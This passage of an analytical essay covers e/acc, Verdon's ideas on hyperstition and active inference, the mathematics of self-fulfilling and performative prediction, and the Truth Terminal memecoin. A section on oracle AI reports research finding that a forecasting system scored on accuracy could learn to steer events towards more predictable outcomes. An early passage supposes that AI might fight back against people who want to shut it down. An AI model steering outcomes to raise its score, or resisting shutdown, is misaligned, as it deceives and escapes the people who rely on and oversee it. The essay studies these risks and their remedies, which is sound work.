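He also thinks that hostility to machines could cause a war with them. He said that AI models currently have little or no interest in their own survival. They start up, read some notes, do a bit of work and shut down, like the man in the film *Memento* who cannot form new memories. If that changes, people who want to unplug machines and bomb data centres may give them a reason to fight back. He was probably thinking of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known of those he calls "doomers", who wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a data centre by air strike if it broke an international ban on training powerful AI.

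This claim looks the most like Merton's work, since it has the same structure as his example of two nations that arm because each expects war. It also requires Verdon to grant his opponents a good deal, because the machines would have to want to survive, see humans as a threat and be able to resist, which are the developments Yudkowsky warns about. As a remedy, Verdon wants humans and machines to adjust to each other, with human culture supporting the machines' survival and the machines following human wishes.

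Verdon's last claim is that people who warned about AI created the present boom. John Greer, who was making a documentary with Hsu, jokingly asked whether they deserved some credit for it. Verdon answered seriously that they did. He said that they had vividly described a machine as capable as a human, and that the heads of AI companies saw it as a product worth a great deal of money. The companies then used what he called a "cult" to recruit very clever people who were already obsessed with building such a machine. His account doesn't settle whether the warnings did drive the boom.

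If he is right, the pessimists have helped e/acc's cause more than their own. Verdon said in the same conversation that fear holds technology back, yet in this case fear made it arrive sooner. Both could be true, since a story about a dangerous and powerful machine may frighten legislators and also attract investors. But then a story's gloominess alone doesn't show whether it will speed up or slow down technology. On his account, the pessimists' forecast of powerful and valuable AI has come true, but the catastrophe they predicted has not followed.

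Verdon himself has told a frightening story about AI risk, hoping to prevent what it describes. When Hsu asked him to describe a world in which the doomers had won, he said he almost didn't want to think about it, in case he gave them ideas, but he then described it at length. In his account, a world government takes over the leading laboratories, persuades the public that ordinary people can't be trusted with AI, and uses a single all-powerful system to manipulate everyone. He compares it to *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

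### What he takes from Friston

Verdon draws scientific support from Karl Friston, a neuroscientist best known for the free energy principle. StarTalk's *The Simulation Within with Karl Friston* describes the principle as a framework for how the brain organises itself and reduces uncertainty. Verdon uses the part called active inference, the idea that an organism can deal with a wrong prediction either by changing its mind or by acting to make the prediction right. He told Hsu that brains, like language models, predict the future, but that they also steer the world towards what they believe about it.

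The basic formula is

$$F = D_{KL}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)\big] - \ln p(o).$$

Here $o$ is what the organism senses, $s$ is the state of the world that causes it, $q$ is the organism's current guess about that state, and $p$ is its model of how the world produces sensations. The first term measures how far the guess is from the best one possible under the model, given the evidence. The second is surprise, which is large when the sensations are improbable under the model. An organism keeps $F$ low by improving its guess, which reduces the first term, or by acting to get less surprising sensations, which reduces the second.

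A shivering person shows how this is supposed to work. Her model gives a high probability to being warm, because humans who are often cold don't live long. Concluding that she is cold doesn't remove the surprise, so she puts on a coat, and in this sense she makes the world match her prediction. But "prediction" has an unusual meaning here. In the theory, she expects warmth because she needs it, even though she doesn't forecast that she will be warm if she stands still.

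Verdon's argument depends on conflating these two meanings. When Friston's organism chooses between plans, it compares the observations it forecasts under each plan with those it prefers, and it tends to choose the plan with the smallest gap. The gap for a plan $\pi$ is $D_{KL}[q(o \mid \pi)\,\|\,p(o)]$, where $q$ now gives the forecasts and $p$ the preferences. (The organism also favours plans that reduce uncertainty.) A man who forecasts that he will slip if he runs across the ice will walk, because he prefers to stay upright. The fall he forecast doesn't happen because he acted on the forecast. Someone who forecasts an AI disaster and prefers to live should likewise act to prevent it. On a straightforward reading, then, active inference implies that warnings will often prevent what they warn of.

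Verdon came close to making a better version of the argument. He said that the doomers' "only model of the future" is one in which a single AI seizes power, and that a brain works backwards from a goal to find the steps that lead to it. People who can imagine a disaster in detail but nothing else may have nothing to plan towards, and so do little that is useful. This is a reason to describe good futures too, as Greer suggested in the interview when he said that some people want more positive science fiction, but it is not a reason to stop describing bad ones.

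Verdon also connects Friston's free energy with the free energy of physics, the part of a system's energy that can do useful work. The two have similar formulas, but organisms need to keep Friston's quantity low, while Verdon wants civilisation to capture as much of the physical kind as it can. He links them through survival, arguing that a system that predicts its surroundings well lasts longer and gathers more energy. That may be true of animals, but Verdon makes two further claims when he extends it to whole civilisations and treats energy use as the measure of what is good. He said that he was working with people from Friston's lab and that publications were on the way.

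### Inevitable and steerable

If physics guarantees progress, it is hard to see why anybody's attitude matters. In the interview, Verdon said that progress is inevitable because it follows from the second law of thermodynamics, but also that "the world is way more steerable than you think". He told Hsu that nobody has the power to stop progress, but he also said that the results would have been pretty bad if nobody had resisted the doomers.

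A charitable reading reconciles most of this. On that reading, Verdon thinks that progress wins in the long run despite setbacks, and that people decide how quickly it comes, who leads it and how much suffering there is on the way. Hyperstition would then affect how progress happens but not whether it does. He told Fridman something similar, that the laws of physics make the future "better and grander statistically, and we can make it so". But his talk of doom requires belief to be much more powerful than this, because if worrying about AI can bring about the end of civilisation, then progress isn't inevitable.

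The physics that Jezos and bayeslord relied on doesn't show that the universe favours grander civilisations over modest ones. They drew on the work of the physicist Jeremy England and on a theorem about systems that exchange heat with their surroundings. The theorem compares the probability of a process with that of the same process running backwards, and the ratio grows exponentially with the entropy the process produces. It implies that an egg is far more likely to break than to put itself back together, but not that it is more likely to break than to sit in its box. The founders' claim about civilisations would need a conclusion of the second kind. England has argued that matter can drift towards arrangements that absorb more energy, but under particular conditions that nobody has shown to hold for human history.

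A grander civilisation is also not necessarily a better one. Hsu imagined aliens who judge a civilisation by how much of its star's energy it uses, and contrasted this with what he called "ape happiness". Verdon agreed that e/acc wants the first. In a 2022 post, the founders had already written that they had no particular allegiance to biological life. One reader replied with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her death is the "will of the universe", and spends the visit telling her how the nutrients in her body will go back into the soil. People are attracted to the optimism Verdon wants them to spread largely because they expect to enjoy the result, but his measure of progress doesn't require that they do.

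### Did e/acc win?

Verdon believes he has already seen hyperstition work on a large scale. He told Hsu that social media pushes any argument towards two extremes, and that when e/acc began, only one of them, fear of AI, was occupied. He took up the other through a character who was louder than he was. He could write a hundred short posts a day, and they reached far more people than one careful essay. He said that policy gravitates towards clusters of opinion, so a second cluster would stop governments from over-regulating AI. In his words, "we won, right? At least for now."

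The movement attracted attention. In his column *The Automation Race*, the journalist Kevin Roose described a party in November 2023 at which hundreds of people filled a San Francisco nightclub under a banner reading "Accelerate or Die". Andreessen's support mattered more, because he controls a great deal of money. Greer told Verdon that some people at the Berkeley conference treated him as an "info hazard", a piece of information too dangerous to spread, which suggests that Verdon's opponents also think he is influential.

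American policy moved his way too, but the dates suggest other causes. President Biden signed an order on AI safety in October 2023, the same month as Andreessen's manifesto, when e/acc was at its most fashionable. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Policy changed with the president, and few people had voted on AI. Republicans generally oppose regulation, officials in both parties worried about falling behind China, and AI companies and their investors had money at stake whether or not they accepted e/acc's arguments about thermodynamics.

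E/acc may still have had an effect through its wealthy supporters. When Andreessen announced in July 2024 that he was backing Trump, his reasons included cryptocurrency, taxes and the treatment of AI start-ups. The philosopher Vincent Lê, in an essay that Science and Culture's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026) discusses, gives a broader explanation: Andreessen was one of several influential people in Silicon Valley who changed sides because they thought the Democratic government was trying to dictate to them. People with that kind of grievance could have used e/acc's slogans without being persuaded by them.

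In the 2023 discussion, Bayeslord explained e/acc's spread differently from Verdon, presumably as a boast. He said the label went viral because it named beliefs that many people already held. He also said the founders had kept their principles short because they were too busy to write long rebuttals, and that this vagueness had given critics less to attack. On his account, e/acc didn't create its followers' optimism, though it may have helped like-minded people find each other, which can matter in politics.

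The victory was never complete. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although much of the industry wanted the ban. That September, California passed a safety law for the most powerful models. 404 Media argues that Trump ended up slowing AI down, so the accelerationists' bet on him backfired. Verdon himself conceded that the trend might be reversing. In the interview he blamed Anthropic for its dispute with the administration. But by his own account, the dispute left the company's other customers unable to use one of its models, which would be surprising if e/acc had won the government over.

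Critics have also argued that e/acc's style works against its aims. Fortune (2023) quotes the journalist Ezra Klein, who wrote that reactionary futurism is "accelerationist in affect but decelerationist in practice" because its contempt for much of society turns people against growth. If he is right, e/acc's optimism is partly self-defeating. Nobody has measured whether that optimism has attracted more people than it has put off.

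### Verdon and Land

Verdon told Hsu that he is "Landian" in one sense, because he believes capitalism is literally equivalent to an AI algorithm. Verdon and Land both think that markets process information in a way no individual could, that this process has a direction, and that it need not end with humans in charge. E/acc's motto, "accelerate or die", also has some of Land's fatalism. Verdon says that anyone who declines to join in will fade out.

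Land and Verdon disagree about whether people direct hyperstition or are used by it. Land thinks an impersonal process works through people and their beliefs, as the monsters work through the novelist in *In the Mouth of Madness*. Verdon thinks people choose an outcome, believe in it and work out how to get there, and he recommends optimism because he thinks it gives them more control. Land would probably regard this as a comforting illusion, and he could point out that Verdon also believes in a process that nobody can stop.

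Land and Verdon also disagree about the future of humanity. Science and Culture, which is hostile to both men's view of human beings, reports that Land sees capitalism as uniquely able to bring about human extinction in favour of an artificial superintelligence. In the passages it quotes, Lê describes accelerationism as a critique of human narcissism, meant to confront people with the fact that none of their values will last. He adds that Land's ideas "radically diverge" from what is now called accelerationism. Verdon hopes for longer lives, cheaper energy and "symbiotic" relations between people and machines, with everyone owning a personal AI. He expects some machines to separate from humanity entirely and says he is at peace with that, but he doesn't want people to suffer in the process.

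Land and Verdon both think that talk of an apocalypse helps to bring it about, but Land was content to go on writing about it, while Verdon wants the talk to stop. Neither says much about warnings that lead people to prevent something, although Verdon's case against world government is a warning of that kind.

Verdon may be closer to the CCRU in his methods than in his theory. He says that people hyperstition what they believe, while the CCRU thought a fiction could work without anyone believing it. But he built e/acc by posting under a false name, as what he called an "instrumental character", and taking a more extreme position than his own. This is hype in Linda Trent's sense, something put into circulation for its effects. Since Forbes identified him, Verdon has had to defend in his own name a position he first took partly because no one held the opposite extreme.

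## When does a prediction make itself true?

Verdon claims that expecting an outcome makes it more likely. Whether he is right depends on how people's behaviour changes in response to a forecast. A prediction can make itself true only if it shifts people's behaviour towards the predicted outcome, and shifts it far enough. Economists worked out much of the mathematics in 1954. Machine-learning researchers have developed it further since 2020, because computer models now make many of the predictions that people act on.

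### The response function

Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability $p$ that some event will happen, and people read the forecast and react. The response function $f$ gives the probability of the event after they react, $f(p)$. For the return of Halley's comet, $f$ is flat, because forecasts don't affect the comet. For a bank failure, $f$ can rise steeply, because depositors who read that the bank is likely to fail may withdraw their money.

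A forecast of $p$ is correct if the event's probability is $p$ once people have reacted to the forecast, so $f(p) = p$. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. One event can't show whether a forecast of 0.4 was correct, since the event either happens or doesn't. But if a forecaster correctly says 0.4 on many similar occasions, the event should happen on about four in ten of them.

Three invented examples cover the main possibilities. In the inflation example, shoppers who expect prices to jump buy early, which helps push prices up, and $f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p$. In the bank example, depositors ignore a forecast of failure below 0.5, so $f(p) = 0.1$, but rush to withdraw their money at 0.5 or above, so $f(p) = 0.8$. In the epidemic example, people who hear a warning stay at home, and $f(p) = 0.6 - 0.5p$.

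| Published forecast | Real chance of inflation | Real chance that the bank fails | Real chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.15 |

In this example, an inflation forecast is correct only at 0.4, the one solution of $p = 0.2 + 0.5p$. If a forecaster announces 0.9, she alarms shoppers and raises the real chance to 0.65. That is higher than it would be after an accurate forecast, but her forecast is still too high. If she publishes 0.65 the next year, the chance falls to 0.525, and if she then publishes that, it falls to about 0.46. Each round halves the distance from 0.4, because each extra point in the forecast adds only half a point to the real chance. The chance therefore stays well above 0.4 only if someone keeps exaggerating.

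### Is there always a correct forecast?

In a 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because public predictions can falsify themselves. Perdomo (2025) traces the later debate in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and a paper by Herbert Simon on election polls both showed that Morgenstern had been too pessimistic. Grunberg and Modigliani considered the market for an ordinary commodity, in which suppliers who hear a price forecast change their plans and so change the price. Simon considered voters who switch to the candidate who is ahead in a poll, or to the one who is behind.

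Both papers prove that a correct public forecast exists if the response function is continuous (it has no jumps) and bounded (its values stay within limits). Probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, so their response function only needs to be continuous. For a single probability, a graph is enough to prove the result. In a square with the forecast along the bottom and the real chance up the side, the two are equal on the diagonal. The curve of $f$ starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it, so if it has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. The 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a more general result that also covers forecasts of several quantities at once.

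Votes come in whole numbers, so an election's response function always has jumps. These hardly matter if voters change their minds at different points, since each jump is then one vote high, but they matter a great deal if thousands of voters change at the same point.

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that predicting in public is difficult mainly for the same reasons as predicting in private, where nobody hears the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, replies that a public forecaster would need to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe her, so a correct forecast may exist that nobody can find. He also describes later work by Rothschild on crops whose price swings from season to season. Under suitable conditions, the price settles down if the public forecast is perfect, but never does if the forecast is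 imperfect.

In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) modeled an economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

### Two forecasts that would both come true

The 1954 theorem guarantees at least one correct forecast, but there may be several. The bank example has two, although the jump at 0.5 puts it outside the theorem. If the newspapers put the chance of failure at 0.1, depositors stay calm and the chance is 0.1. If the newspapers put it at 0.8, depositors panic and the chance is 0.8. The announcement therefore determines how likely the bank is to fail, and its effect doesn't fade as it did with inflation. If a newspaper says 0.9 and later corrects it to 0.8, the new forecast is correct and the panic continues.

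Hyperstition in its strong sense needs a response function like this, with a second state that people will sustain once an idea has moved them into it. Positive feedback is not enough, though Land described hyperstition that way. The inflation example also has positive feedback, but each round is weaker than the last, so the effect fades.

The response doesn't need to jump. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, with the smooth response function

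$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9).$$

The second term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so all three forecasts are correct. But 0.6 is a tipping point if the newspaper keeps publishing the latest figure. A forecast of 0.7 produces a real chance of about 0.72, and later forecasts climb towards 0.9. A forecast of 0.5 produces a real chance of about 0.48, and later forecasts sink towards 0.1.

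For this to happen, people must react strongly enough to the forecast. Between any two correct forecasts, the real chance has to rise by exactly as much as the forecast does. At the invented bank, both rise by 0.7. If each extra point in the forecast always adds less than a point to the chance, as with inflation, there can be only one correct forecast, and no announcement can establish another. Anyone who claims that an idea has made itself true in the strong sense is therefore claiming that, over some range, raising the forecast by ten points raised the real chance by at least ten.

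To explain how such a strong response can arise, Palacio-Vera divides people into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits. Each person has a threshold, the share of others she must expect to act before she changes her own choice. If the trackers' thresholds vary widely, the queue at the bank grows gradually as the forecast gets worse, but if most have roughly the same threshold, it forms all at once.

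He finds that in a group made up almost entirely of trackers, a public forecast that everyone believes can be correct even if a correct private forecast was impossible. This is presumably because people had no settled expectations to predict before the announcement. The forecaster's main difficulty is then getting people to believe her. If there are enough hermits, the group settles down by itself, and she can be right without knowing how far people trust her.

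### Warnings that prevent what they predict

In the epidemic example, a higher forecast makes an epidemic less likely. If experts announce that there is no danger, nobody takes precautions, and the chance of an epidemic is 0.6. If they announce a chance of 0.6, people stay at home, and the chance falls to 0.3. The experts correctly stated the chance if the public did nothing, but announcing it made their forecast wrong. Critics who look back over many such warnings will find that epidemics followed only half as often as forecast, and may call the experts alarmists.

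The only correct forecast is 0.4, because $0.6 - 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.4$. A forecaster who only wants to be right should say 0.4, but one who wants fewer epidemics should give a higher number, since a forecast of 0.6 lowers the chance to 0.3 and a forecast of 0.9 lowers it to 0.15. If the forecaster starts at 0.6 and keeps publishing the resulting chance as the next forecast, the forecasts go to 0.3, 0.45 and then 0.375, alternating above and below 0.4 and getting closer each time. If the reaction were strong enough, the forecasts would not get closer to the correct one. For example, if $f(p) = 1 - p$, a first forecast of 0.9 leads to 0.1, then back to 0.9, and so on indefinitely.

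Sometimes no forecast can be correct. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified Covid-19 example in which policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections is above one half, and distancing always works. Any forecast above one half then leads to few infections, and any forecast of one half or less leads to many. Scholars call this the prophet's dilemma.

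Their solution is to make a forecast for each possible reaction. In the Covid-19 example, the forecaster announces that there will be many infections without distancing and few with it. Both statements are true whatever policymakers decide, and the policymakers still learn what they need to know. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, similarly projects temperatures for different levels of emissions. The method works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the reaction it names. If frightened people also stay at home on their own initiative, the forecaster has to allow for that separately.

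### Financial models that change markets

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found similar effects in finance, where traders react to a mathematical model rather than a published probability. In his book *An Engine, Not a Camera*, he uses the term "performativity" for the effect of economists' models on the markets they describe. In its strong form, traders' use of a model makes the market behave more as the model describes. He calls the opposite effect "counterperformativity".

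His main example is the Black–Scholes–Merton formula for pricing options, contracts that give someone the right to buy or sell a share later at a price agreed now. (This Merton is the economist Robert C. Merton, the sociologist's son.) When an options exchange opened in Chicago in 1973, prices often differed noticeably from the formula's. Traders began to carry sheets of the formula's prices. They bought options that looked cheap by comparison and sold those that looked expensive, which pushed market prices towards the formula's. They could do this without believing the formula, just as the CCRU thought people could act on hype without believing it. Within a few years, market prices closely matched the formula's. Trading also became cheaper during those years, which would have brought prices closer to the formula's anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of the change the formula caused.

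Counterperformativity may have contributed to the stock-market crash of October 1987. Portfolio insurance, a technique from the same body of theory, limits losses by selling as prices fall. It works if the seller is too small to move the market, but by 1987 so many funds were using it that their selling probably pushed prices down further, which required them to sell still more. Under the theory, a one-day fall as large as the one that followed was practically impossible. The funds were caught in a positive feedback loop of the kind Land described, but this loop made their theory less true.

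### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers encountered the same problem in models that institutions use to make decisions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that predicts which loan applicants will fail to repay and charges the risky ones more interest, which makes them more likely to default. When the bank retrains its model, the new data already reflect the old model's effects.

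They write $\theta$ for the parameters of a model, the numbers that determine its predictions. $Z$ is one item of data, such as an applicant's details together with whether she repaid. $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of the data that results when the institution uses model $\theta$, and the loss $\ell(Z;\theta)$ is the penalty for that model's error on $Z$. Ordinary machine learning assumes a single distribution that stays the same whichever model people use. Here each model has its own, and the average penalty that a model earns on the data it produces is its performative risk,

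$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z;\theta).$$

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this model produces, so that retraining gives back the same model:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\, \ell(Z;\theta).$$

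A stable model corresponds to a correct forecast, and the institution may reach one by repeatedly retraining on the latest data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this procedure settles on a single stable model, from any starting point, if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model, measured by the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to rearrange one distribution into the other. $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change, and $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss must rise as the model moves away from the best one.

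In the inflation example, the model is a single number, the forecast $p$, and the data record only whether inflation came ($y = 1$) or not ($y = 0$). With the squared error $(y - p)^2$ as the loss, the slope with respect to $p$ is $2(p - y)$, which changes by 2 for each unit of change in $p$ or $y$, so $\beta = 2$. The curvature is also 2, so $\gamma = 2$ and the limit $\gamma/\beta$ is 1. For a yes-or-no event, the earth mover's distance is the difference between the two probabilities, so $\varepsilon$ is the slope of the response function, 0.5. Since 0.5 is less than 1, the condition holds and retraining converges. The theorem's formula for the speed, $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, gives 0.5, so the error should halve each time, as it did.

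The epidemic example also has $\varepsilon = 0.5$, because only the size of the slope matters. The invented bank has no finite $\varepsilon$, since a tiny change in the forecast around 0.5 moves the real chance by 0.7. Retraining still settles, but on 0.1 or 0.8 depending on the first forecast. The theorem matters for hyperstition because it shows that an early story can decide where things end up only when $\varepsilon$ is above the limit.

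*Performative Prediction* also gives examples showing that retraining may never settle if any one of the three conditions fails. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise warns that there is no guarantee of settling in that case, and calls $\varepsilon$ the "performative effect". Perdomo and colleagues illustrated the theory with real credit data and simulated applicants who changed details such as how many credit lines they had open to look safer. But the researchers chose how strongly the applicants would react, so the simulation doesn't measure how strongly real borrowers react.

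### Why scoring for accuracy can reward steering

If a forecast changes the outcome, a forecaster can improve her score by changing the world instead of describing it better. Suppose someone pays the inflation forecaster according to her squared error, so that a smaller error earns more. If the real chance of inflation is $f$, her expected error is

$$f(1-p)^2 + (1-f)p^2 = f(1 - 2p) + p^2,$$

and putting in $f = 0.2 + 0.5p$ reduces this to $0.2 + 0.1p$. The correct forecast, 0.4, gives an expected error of 0.24. Announcing that inflation is impossible gives 0.2, the best score available, although inflation will then come one time in five. In the language of performative prediction, 0.4 is stable and 0 is optimal.

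Boeken and colleagues split the expected error into two parts, which explains the result. One is the squared gap between forecast and reality, $(f-p)^2$, and the other is the unpredictability of the event itself, $f(1-f)$, which is greatest when the chances are even. With a forecast of 0.4, the first part is zero and the second is 0.24. A forecast of 0 lowers the real chance to 0.2, so the first part is 0.04 and the second is 0.16. The total is then 0.20 instead of 0.24, because the forecast is less accurate but the event is easier to predict.

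Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studied a general form of this example, in which the real chance moves part of the way towards the forecast. He also added audits that penalise a forecaster more heavily the further her forecast is from what she privately expects. Under his formula, the best forecast for the inflation example is $0.4 - 0.1/k$, where $k$ is the strength of the penalty (or 0, if that is negative). She announces 0.3 with $k = 1$ and 0.39 with $k = 10$, so harsher audits bring her closer to 0.4, but she never reaches it. Chan proposes paying a fixed salary and leaving the audit as the only incentive, but he doesn't know how to impose a penalty on an algorithm.

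The more influence the forecast has, the worse this gets. If the response function is $f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p$, the only correct forecast is 0.5, but its expected error of 0.25 is the highest of any forecast. Announcing 0 or 1 gives an expected error of 0.1. In *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic prove more generally that retraining can reliably lead to the only stable model even when that model has the worst score of any. Self-defeating forecasts leave less room for this problem. In the epidemic example, the best-scoring forecast is 0.425, close to the correct 0.4.

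A forecaster who can choose between two correct forecasts will prefer the one with the more predictable outcome. For the invented bank, a 0.1 chance of failure has an unpredictability of 0.09 and a 0.8 chance has 0.16, so the forecaster reassures people, which happens to be good for depositors. If a panic raised the chance of failure to 0.95, the unpredictability would be about 0.05, and the same payment would reward the forecaster for starting a panic.

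Steering can also be impossible to detect. Boeken and colleagues give a numerical example that fits a hospital choosing between two treatments. One works half the time and the other a quarter of the time, and the hospital will use whichever has the higher forecast. A truthful forecaster has an expected error of 0.25, because the better treatment's outcome is as hard to predict as a coin toss. If he claims that the better treatment works only 20% of the time, the hospital chooses the worse one and his expected error drops to about 0.19. His forecast for the treatment the hospital uses matches its true success rate, and the false forecast goes untested because the hospital doesn't use the better treatment.

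Such cases are common. Oesterheld and colleagues examined proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster with no influence on events does best by reporting what she believes. They prove that if response functions vary smoothly and at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a correct one. In a simulation with five possible outcomes and 948 random response functions, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.1. For a yes-or-no event, a scoring rule can be designed to keep the error as small as desired, but its stakes would have to vary enormously. It might pay millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can keep the error arbitrarily small.

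Researchers disagree about whether steering is a fault. Perdomo, who also worked on the 2020 paper, argues that a good predictor in a social setting should steer. He proves that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, even if the response function has jumps. But these forecasts can be useless. In his example, the real chance is 0.01 above any forecast up to 0.5 and 0.01 below any higher one, so no single forecast is ever correct. A forecaster who switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated, yet has an expected error of about 0.25, no better than guessing a coin toss. Announcing 0 instead would reduce both the real chance and the expected error to 0.01.

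Perdomo is right that calibration alone is a poor goal, but so is accuracy when predictions are used to steer events. The forecaster who announces 0 brings about a predictable world, and whether that world is good depends on what the event is. Oesterheld and colleagues consider such a forecaster dishonest. Perdomo also says that people need to rethink what they want predictions to achieve. The disagreement would be smaller if people scored a predictor directly on the outcomes they wanted. Boeken and colleagues suggest something like this for the hospital, which could pay the forecaster according to how well patients do, plus a bonus for accuracy too small to make choosing the worse treatment worthwhile. But the hospital would have to know roughly how much the treatments' results differ.

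### Forecasts by AI systems

Oesterheld and colleagues were concerned with oracle AI, a proposed design for a safe system that makes predictions but doesn't pursue goals in the world. If people act on its predictions, however, a system trained to get the best possible score could learn to issue whatever forecasts make events easiest to predict, even if nobody intended this. The incentive appears when the score depends on events that the system's published forecasts have affected. Training on past events doesn't create it, because the forecasts can't change those events.

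Oesterheld and colleagues recommend training a system so that it gets no credit for its influence on the outcome. At each step the developers treat the chances that followed the last forecast as fixed, and adjust the system to match them. This is again repeated retraining, and if it settles, the final forecast is correct. They show that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, come close to the same result if each trader is small. If there are several correct forecasts, the starting point determines which one the system reaches, so an honest AI could still settle on 0.8 for the invented bank. Boeken and colleagues mention work by Rubi Hudson, one of Oesterheld's co-authors, in which several forecasters compete and one gains only what the others lose.

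Simpler systems can have the same problem without any steering. Eurasia Review's *When AI Predicts Your Future, It Can Help Make That Future Happen*, an opinion piece, imagines a model that predicts an employee will resign. Her managers stop training her and pass her over for promotion, and she leaves. The company counts the prediction as correct, although it can't tell whether she was already likely to leave or her managers drove her out. The article recommends recording what managers did because of the forecast, as well as whether it came true.

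Another remedy from Boeken and colleagues is to estimate how unpredictable the event was and subtract that from the forecaster's error, so that she can't improve her score by making the world easier to predict. But for a yes-or-no event, the estimate requires at least two observations made under the same conditions, so this remedy can't be used for a catastrophe that could happen only once. One published forecast and one outcome aren't enough to tell even whether the response function slopes up or down.

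## How strong are self-fulfilling effects where they have been measured?

Researchers can sometimes measure how strongly people respond to a prediction by repeating a situation many times and varying what they tell people. They have done this since the 1960s in studies of schoolteachers, pop songs and elections. Most of the effects they found were small, and many faded.

The strength of a self-fulfilling effect depends largely on what the prediction is about. A banknote would be worthless if people stopped expecting others to accept it. People may build a machine because they believe it will work, but their belief can't make it run. Many outcomes fall in between. People may choose a song because they think it is popular, but they can also hear whether they like it.

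*Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) describes an accident that shows the difference between outcomes that depend on expectations and those that don't. On the night of the 2018 congressional elections, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread some partial counts, and its live forecast jumped to a 60% chance that the Republicans would hold the House of Representatives. Odds on the betting site PredictIt soon moved above 50% for the Republicans, and yields on American government bonds rose briefly. The mistake moved prices within minutes because prices depend on what traders expect, but it did not change the votes already cast, and the Democrats won the House.

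### Truth Terminal and its coin

In 2024 Andy Ayrey, an AI researcher, ran a chatbot called Truth Terminal that posted on X. According to Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?*, the bot came out of his project Infinite Backrooms, in which two AI instances talked to each other endlessly. Those conversations produced a mock religion based on an obscene picture that internet users had tricked each other into opening for more than twenty years. The bot preached it to its followers, and Ayrey and others around the project called the whole thing a hyperstition.

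On 9 July Marc Andreessen sent the bot about $50,000 in bitcoin. It had told him it might launch a token that only people who interacted with the bot enough could buy. The Defiant's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts Its Own Memecoin* reports that users then began "farming" interactions with the bot, so people were acting on the expectation of a coin before one existed.

In October an anonymous developer created a coin called GOAT on Pump.fun, a website where anyone can launch a cryptocurrency in minutes, and the bot endorsed it. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, gave its value as 300 million dollars on 22 October. It passed a billion in mid-November and had lost more than 90% of that by the following spring. These values are the latest price multiplied by the number of coins, so they greatly overstate what people paid, and the holders could never all have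 sold at that price.

Early reports said that an AI had created the coin. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) corrects this and adds that Ayrey admitted the bot was only semi-autonomous and often relied on human discretion. Still, the episode is an impressive demonstration of hyperstition. A joke religion led to a market value in the hundreds of millions with no product behind it, and buyers only had to expect that somebody would pay more later.

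In a laboratory experiment reported in *Behavioural Effects and Market Dynamics in Field and Laboratory Experimental Asset Markets*, prices formed early from the traders' initial beliefs and then barely moved. The market stayed overpriced even though half of the traders realised that it was.

But GOAT is an example chosen after it had succeeded, and its story involved a famous investor and a great deal of press coverage. People were launching thousands of coins a day on Pump.fun that autumn, and nearly all of them soon became worthless, although their promoters talked them up too. So even where value consists of belief, most attempts to create that belief fail.

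### Songs with false popularity

The best experiment on self-fulfilling popularity comes from the sociologists Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts, who built a website where people could listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market* describes an earlier version with 14,341 participants, some of whom could see how often other people had downloaded each song. Showing the download counts made the hits bigger and harder to predict, although the best songs rarely did badly.

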